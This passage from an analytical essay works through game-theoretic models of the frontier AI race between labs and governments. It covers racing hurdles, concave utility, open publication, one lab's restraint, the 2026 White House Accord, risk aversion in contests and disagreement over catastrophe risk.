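| Contest's share of the added risk | 75% starting risk | 25% starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
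| Average | 65% | 44% |

For a starting risk of 25%, Gan readjusts κ so that racing labs still choose a 50% research share. The common rule then lowers the risk to 4%, so racing adds 21 points instead of 69. The racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and the contest accounts for less than half of the added risk on average.

At still lower starting risks, below about 12%, the labs would race even if speed won them nothing. When the starting risk is 10%, a month of delay from racing speed is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that three labs require without any contest. If the 5% to 10% medians from surveys of AI researchers are right, we should therefore expect impatience and the externality alone to keep labs at or above the assumed speed.

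### Adding curvature

Gan's labs value their stakes linearly. With concave utility, u(4B) and u(B) replace the winner's and the loser's stakes in the payoff. In terms of enmity, the prize share becomes

π = e/(N − (N − 1)e),

which gives the paper's value of one half for linear labs, whose enmity is 0.75. Suppose a loser has 10 times the catastrophe level and the winner 40, on the scale of the earlier worked example. If κ stays at 0.075, the racing hurdle changes as follows. (The formula and the two lower rows are not in the paper.)

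| Utility | Enmity | Racing hurdle | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the paper | 0.75 | 8.3% | 75% |
| Logarithmic | 0.38 | 3.3% | between 33% and 49% |
| γ = 2 | 0.08 | 1.2% | between 12% and 33% |

The ranges come from cases the paper reports. It gives a risk of 33% for a hurdle of 2.75% and 49% for a hurdle of 4.5%. The higher hurdle applies when the contest is half as sensitive to speed.

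Curvature lowers only the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest. A lab with γ = 2 places little value on the prize, but it is still impatient and still ignores the harm to its rivals, so curvature cannot bring the hurdle below 0.75% or the risk below 12%. It does not change the common rule, which does not depend on the prize. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest makes up a smaller part of the hurdle, so logarithmic utility lowers the hurdle only from 1.7% to 1.1%.

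The effect also depends on how well off the loser is. If a loser has only twice the catastrophe level and the winner has eight times that level, the hurdle is 6.8% with logarithmic utility and 3.8% with γ = 2.

A more basic objection to this calculation is that Gan chose κ to make labs race at the assumed speed. An analyst who accepted both that speed and curved utility would have to raise κ until the hurdle returned to 8.3%, and the catastrophe probability would again be 75%. For logarithmic labs, a year's head start would then have to multiply the odds of winning by 15 instead of 2.5. With γ = 2, a single month's lead would have to multiply them by four. Labs with strongly concave utility would race this fast only if small leads were nearly decisive. Whether curvature restrains them therefore depends on how much a lead is worth, and the paper has no evidence on that.

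### More labs, and open publication

Adding a competitor raises the hurdle because each lab is then responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. With two labs, the hurdle is 5% and the risk is 53%. With four, the hurdle is 10.6%, and the labs put everything except the safety share into research, which raises the risk to 81%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger stays the same however many labs share it. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, and each lab may do less research as more join. Total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

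The paper's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, each would stop at a 6% risk, as it would under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The externality would also disappear, because one lab's research would bring the shared finish line closer by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much danger. Each month the lab gained would therefore come with the full V.

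Lifland and colleagues rely on a similar incentive when they propose that companies set aside a fixed portion of their computing power for safety research and publish nearly everything they do with it. A company that used this portion for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Full openness about capabilities would be less reliable, because in practice labs publish late and leave things out, either of which brings back a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which are not in the model. A rival that read them and published nothing would not want to slow down, even if the three labs did.

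### One lab's restraint

Suppose one lab adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% and the other two choose their own shares in response. The other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs had adopted the rule's share, the risk would have fallen to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction. Less drastic restraint achieves a similar fraction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

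Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own AI. If its rivals hadn't slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. The rivals slow a little because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they are still racing each other, so their hurdle drops only from 8.3% to about 7.6%. (Both calculations use the paper's formulas but don't appear in it.) With a smaller prize, some restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

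The restrained lab also gives up almost all chance of winning the prize. If all three labs pledged to follow the common rule, each would gain by breaking the pledge, because another month of delay would be worth 0.25% to the industry, while a racing lab would demand 8.3% to wait that long. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's model, this one has no inspections or retaliation to enforce the pledge.

Anthropic is trying a small amount of restraint on its own. According to Parekh, the company already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei wants to put into law. The model doesn't estimate the effect of such a limit, but its results suggest that Anthropic's example will reduce risk much less than a law binding its rivals.

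### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves any legislation for later, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

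In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. It sets no limit on research, so a lab gains as much as before from finishing early. Turning the four layers into law, a possibility raised in the text, would not change that gain. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a critic of the accord, made a similar point, telling Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics".

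The audits could still reduce risk if they led labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing risk would fall from 75% to 54%, while a common rule with the same safety share would bring it to 4%. The labs lose part of the benefit by speeding up, because a month of delay removes less danger once AI is safer. They speed up until they have no computing power left for customers. Better safety research also makes the labs speed up. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% if they kept their old speed, but the increase in speed brings it to 66%.

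Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies one lab under a regulator instead of a race. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the extra work done early, cuts a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%, without delaying any advance in capability. Competing labs would probably undo some of that reduction by speeding up.

Catching misaligned systems may be the accord's main contribution, but none of these figures measures how well the auditors would do it. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards limited capability research and bound every company, they would amount to the common rule. However, competitors who agree to slow down together may face antitrust suits.

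## Whether real racers weigh the shared loss this way

The labs in Gan's model, the players in Tan's and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's are all risk-neutral. Risk aversion, modeled as concave utility, would make most of them more careful. But real companies, governments and leaders may not be risk-averse, and those that are may doubt that the catastrophe will happen or may fear losing the race as much as they fear the catastrophe.

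### Companies, governments and leaders

Economists usually treat a company as risk-neutral because its shareholders own many other assets. When one company fails, another may do well, so shareholders want each company to maximise its expected profit. This reasoning fails for a shared catastrophe, which would destroy the rest of the shareholders' wealth too.

Suppose an investor has wealth of 100, including a stake in an AI lab that is worth 5 now and will be worth 20 if the lab wins. This example is not from a published model. A lab that counted only its own value would accept up to a 75% risk of catastrophe if it were otherwise sure to win, because a 25% chance of 20 is worth 5. The win would raise the investor's total wealth from 100 to 115, so even with linear utility the investor should accept a risk of at most 13%. With logarithmic utility, and a catastrophe as bad as having wealth fall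 to 1, the limit is 3%. A lab can therefore take far more risk than its owners would choose, even if nobody there enjoys taking risks.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar split, in which companies that deploy AI systems without checking them keep the gains while society bears most of the risk.

A government that acts for its citizens should be more cautious, because most people's utility is concave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI-driven growth and existential risk, models a planner whose utility has a curvature (γ) above 1, so huge increases in consumption add little to it. But the study warns that its formula assumes the same number describes both how an individual trades consumption today for consumption later and how much existential risk humanity will accept. Economists estimate curvature from choices about things like savings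 and insurance, which don't involve extinction, so a measured γ of 1.5 is only weak evidence of how a government would treat a gamble with everyone's lives.

Governments may also care less about how much they have than about how much more they have than their rivals. Such preferences can remove the deterrent altogether, because a shared catastrophe leaves both sides level. The next table uses the shares from the earlier worked example, with linear utility, and subtracts part of the rival's share from the state's own. (This calculation is not from a published model.)

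| Weight on the rival's share | Enmity | q*, 90% likely to win | q*, 60% likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |

In the last row, the state cares only about its lead. Restraint and catastrophe both leave it with no lead, so it sees them as equally good and races whenever it is more likely to win than to lose. In the middle row, the state also wants wealth for its own sake, but it would still rather see everyone ruined than lose to its rival. Few governments are likely to be as extreme as the state in the last row, but even a moderate concern with relative power can outweigh the fear of catastrophe.

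Leaders also have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that their model treats each state as one rational actor, although a governing party in the United States also wants to win the next presidential election. Electoral competition can favour short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A leader who expects to leave office before anything goes wrong has less reason to give up a popular race.

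One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that a leader may also hope superintelligence will extend their own life. Papenhausen replied that the heads of AI companies might well think this way, but that most people in government do not. A commenter then predicted that people in government would start to think this way at about the same time as they began to take the risk of extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

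Age makes a large difference here. In the earlier calculation with Bostrom's numbers, a population with 40 years left on average would accept a risk of about 11% to avoid waiting five years for perfectly safe superintelligence. If a leader has 15 years left on average and the same prospect of 1,400 more, the figure is about 28%, because the leader has a better than one-in-four chance of dying during the wait. (This case is not in Bostrom's paper.)

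### When risk-averse contestants try harder

Even a racer with concave utility might not hold back. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) found that the more risk-averse of two contestants always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where the loser doesn't have to pay for its effort. They found no general result without limited liability.

Sahm (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests*, explains why caution can either raise or lower effort in a contest. Effort is like buying lottery tickets. A cautious person has a reason to buy fewer, because the money is gone whether or not they win, and a reason to buy more, because each ticket makes losing less likely.

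Which effect is stronger depends largely on who pays. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) compares contests in which everyone pays for their effort with contests in which only the winner does. Its example of the second kind is a professional golfer whose sponsor covers all expenses in return for a share of any winnings.

Suppose two contestants each have 100 and compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In equilibrium, each spends the following amount. (The numbers are not in the paper, but they follow from its formulas.)

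| | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 25 | 22.4 |
| Only the winner pays | 33.3 | 38.6 |

If all contestants bear the loss, it hurts a risk-averse contestant most after a defeat, when it has the least money, so the contestant spends less. If only the winner bears the loss, a risk-averse contestant bears it only when rich, when it matters little. Spending more then works like insurance against defeat.

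The first result also requires contestants to be prudent, meaning they would rather face a given gamble when they are richer. Constant-relative-risk-aversion utility has this property whenever γ is above 0. In an example by Sahm, a contestant who is risk-averse but not prudent makes the same effort as a risk-neutral opponent. Most experiments find that risk-averse people make less effort in contests, and Sahm suggests this may be because they also tend to be prudent.

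An AI lab that spends its investors' money is much like the sponsored golfer. If the lab loses the race, its investors bear most of the cost of the chips. Its founders might therefore race harder if they were more risk-averse. Gan mentions in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the effect of risk attitudes depends on liability, but leaves risk aversion out of the model.

Cutting safety is a different kind of payment. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team pays for its cuts only if it wins, because nobody uses a loser's AI. That looks like the golfer's contest, yet concave utility made the teams safer. The reason is that the winner pays with a chance of losing everything, instead of with a slice of its winnings. Curvature makes a slice of a large prize matter less, but makes total ruin matter more compared with the gap between winning and losing. The same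 risk-averse lab might therefore spend more on chips and also take more care over safety. (None of these papers makes the comparison.)

### An experiment with a private loss

In the online experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han also tested whether people's attitude to risk affects how they race. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. To measure that attitude, they first had each person pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, with each point worth two pence.

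The participants then raced in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, a safe move advanced a company one step and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were tied.

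A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. As in the earlier models by Han and co-authors, the probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. The table shows how often people played unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | People | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
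| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The gamble people chose did not predict how they raced. Those who chose riskier gambles played slightly safer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

People did play unsafe more often when the maximum risk was only 10%. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

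The opponent's last move mattered much more. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would also play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, after allowing for the player's own last move and position in the race. The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker. In the two most detailed versions of the analysis, the effect applies to pairs who have both just played safe, and it is statistically significant in only one.

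Some of the unsafe play was a sensible response to the rules, whatever a player's attitude to risk. Players chose the unsafe move more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90%, but a single unsafe move in a nine-round race carried a risk of only 10%. That one move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Playing unsafe once against such a rival was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both players were always safe and 12 if the player was unsafe in every round. (These averages follow from the rules but are not in the paper.)

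The loss was private because only the winner risked the setback, or each player separately if they tied, and the risk depended only on that player's own unsafe moves. Making the loser share the setback would have changed little under these rules. Someone who always played safe against a reckless rival ended a nine-round race with about 5 points, and a 90% chance of a shared setback would have cut that to about half a point on average.

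The stakes were also tiny, with a prize worth £2 and a fixed £2 for taking part that a setback did not affect. Even a person with γ = 2 should be almost risk-neutral over such small sums, so the finding that risk preferences did not matter is weak evidence about how anyone would treat the loss of everything. The tendency to copy an opponent is more relevant to a shared loss, because in a coordination game each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

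### Is defeat as bad as catastrophe?

Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is "likely not realistic", and their formula can show how much that assumption matters. In their example, where winning is worth 1.5 times as much as an agreement to hold back, the agreement is stable at a 10% risk of catastrophe as long as the first side to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. If defeat were half as good as the agreement, that limit would fall to 61%, because a cheat who lost the race would still keep something. (The second figure is not in the paper.)

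The correction works in the opposite direction if the rival is already racing and a state that holds back is sure to lose. A state that considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad would then accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. If defeat is half as good as the agreement, the state would accept a risk of at most 67%. Treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad therefore makes agreements look more stable, and races harder to leave, than they are.

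The paper also understates how much the risk of a shared catastrophe discourages breaking an agreement. It gives a level of risk above which nobody should break the agreement, even if they are certain to win. If U(W) is the value of winning, the printed formula for this level is 1/U(W), which gives 67% in the example. The correct formula is 1 − 1/U(W), which gives 33%.

How bad defeat would be depends on the rival. Another comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a victorious rival is unlikely to wipe out the loser and may share many of its values. This is more plausible for two American companies than for two hostile states. The level of enmity in the race models is assumed rather than measured. Quotations such as "Better dead than Red" are poor evidence of what a government would do if it actually faced that choice.

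### What decision-makers believe

Racers can act only on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues make this point about their own model and argue that governments and the public have become more worried since 2023. They cite an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the network of safety institutes that followed.

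This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that a moratorium has become more attractive. In their model, a moratorium's appeal depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the gain from winning, which neither opinion polls nor summits measure. Governments can also change course. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of their examples, the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023.

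The heads of the leading Western labs say the danger is real. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* summarised their views in August 2026. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had each put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. Sam Altman had said only that it was "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that development needed to slow down.

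Papenhausen concludes that, by these leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. That conclusion depends on how they value the outcomes as well as on how likely they think disaster is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game at a 10% risk of catastrophe, so an estimate of 10% doesn't settle which game they are in. In the earlier worked example, a racer with a 90% chance of winning should race at a 10% risk if its utility is linear or logarithmic, but not if γ is 1.5.

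It is therefore hard to infer a leader's utility from their decision to keep racing. They might value power almost linearly, expect their rivals to go ahead anyway, or believe that their own AI would be safer.

Governments have said less about probabilities. The White House Accord of September 2026 suggests that the US government takes some risks from AI seriously, but not that it thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing down. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that President Xi Jinping had mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in a recent speech, but that outsiders find such remarks hard to interpret. A leader who mentions a risk may still put it at 1%, which in the worked example is too low to deter any racer with linear or logarithmic utility.

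Voters appear more worried than their governments. The same post cites a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Public opinion affects the race only if it changes what leaders do.

If two racers disagree about the risk, the one who thinks it is lower can impose it on the other. Suppose two states have logarithmic utility and the shares in the worked example, and a state that races alone is certain to win. One state thinks a race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, and the other thinks it carries 5%. Mutual restraint is worth 3.91 to each, but the second state expects 0.95 × 4.605, or 4.37, from racing alone, so it races.

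The worried state now has no good option. By its own estimate, holding back is worth 0.75 × 2.303, or 1.73. Racing as well gives it an even chance of winning and is worth 2.59. It therefore joins the race, although it would not have started one and expects to end up a third worse off than under mutual restraint. If the worried state is right about the risk, the doubter has made itself worse off too. (This example is not from a published model.)

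More racers make this problem worse, because it takes only one lab that underestimates the danger to start a race. If each of five labs independently has a one-in-five chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to race, the chance that at least one will is 67%.

To restrain the doubter, the worried state would have to persuade it that the risk is above 15%, the point at which racing alone stops being worthwhile in this example. That may be difficult without evidence the doubter can check for itself, because a state that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger.
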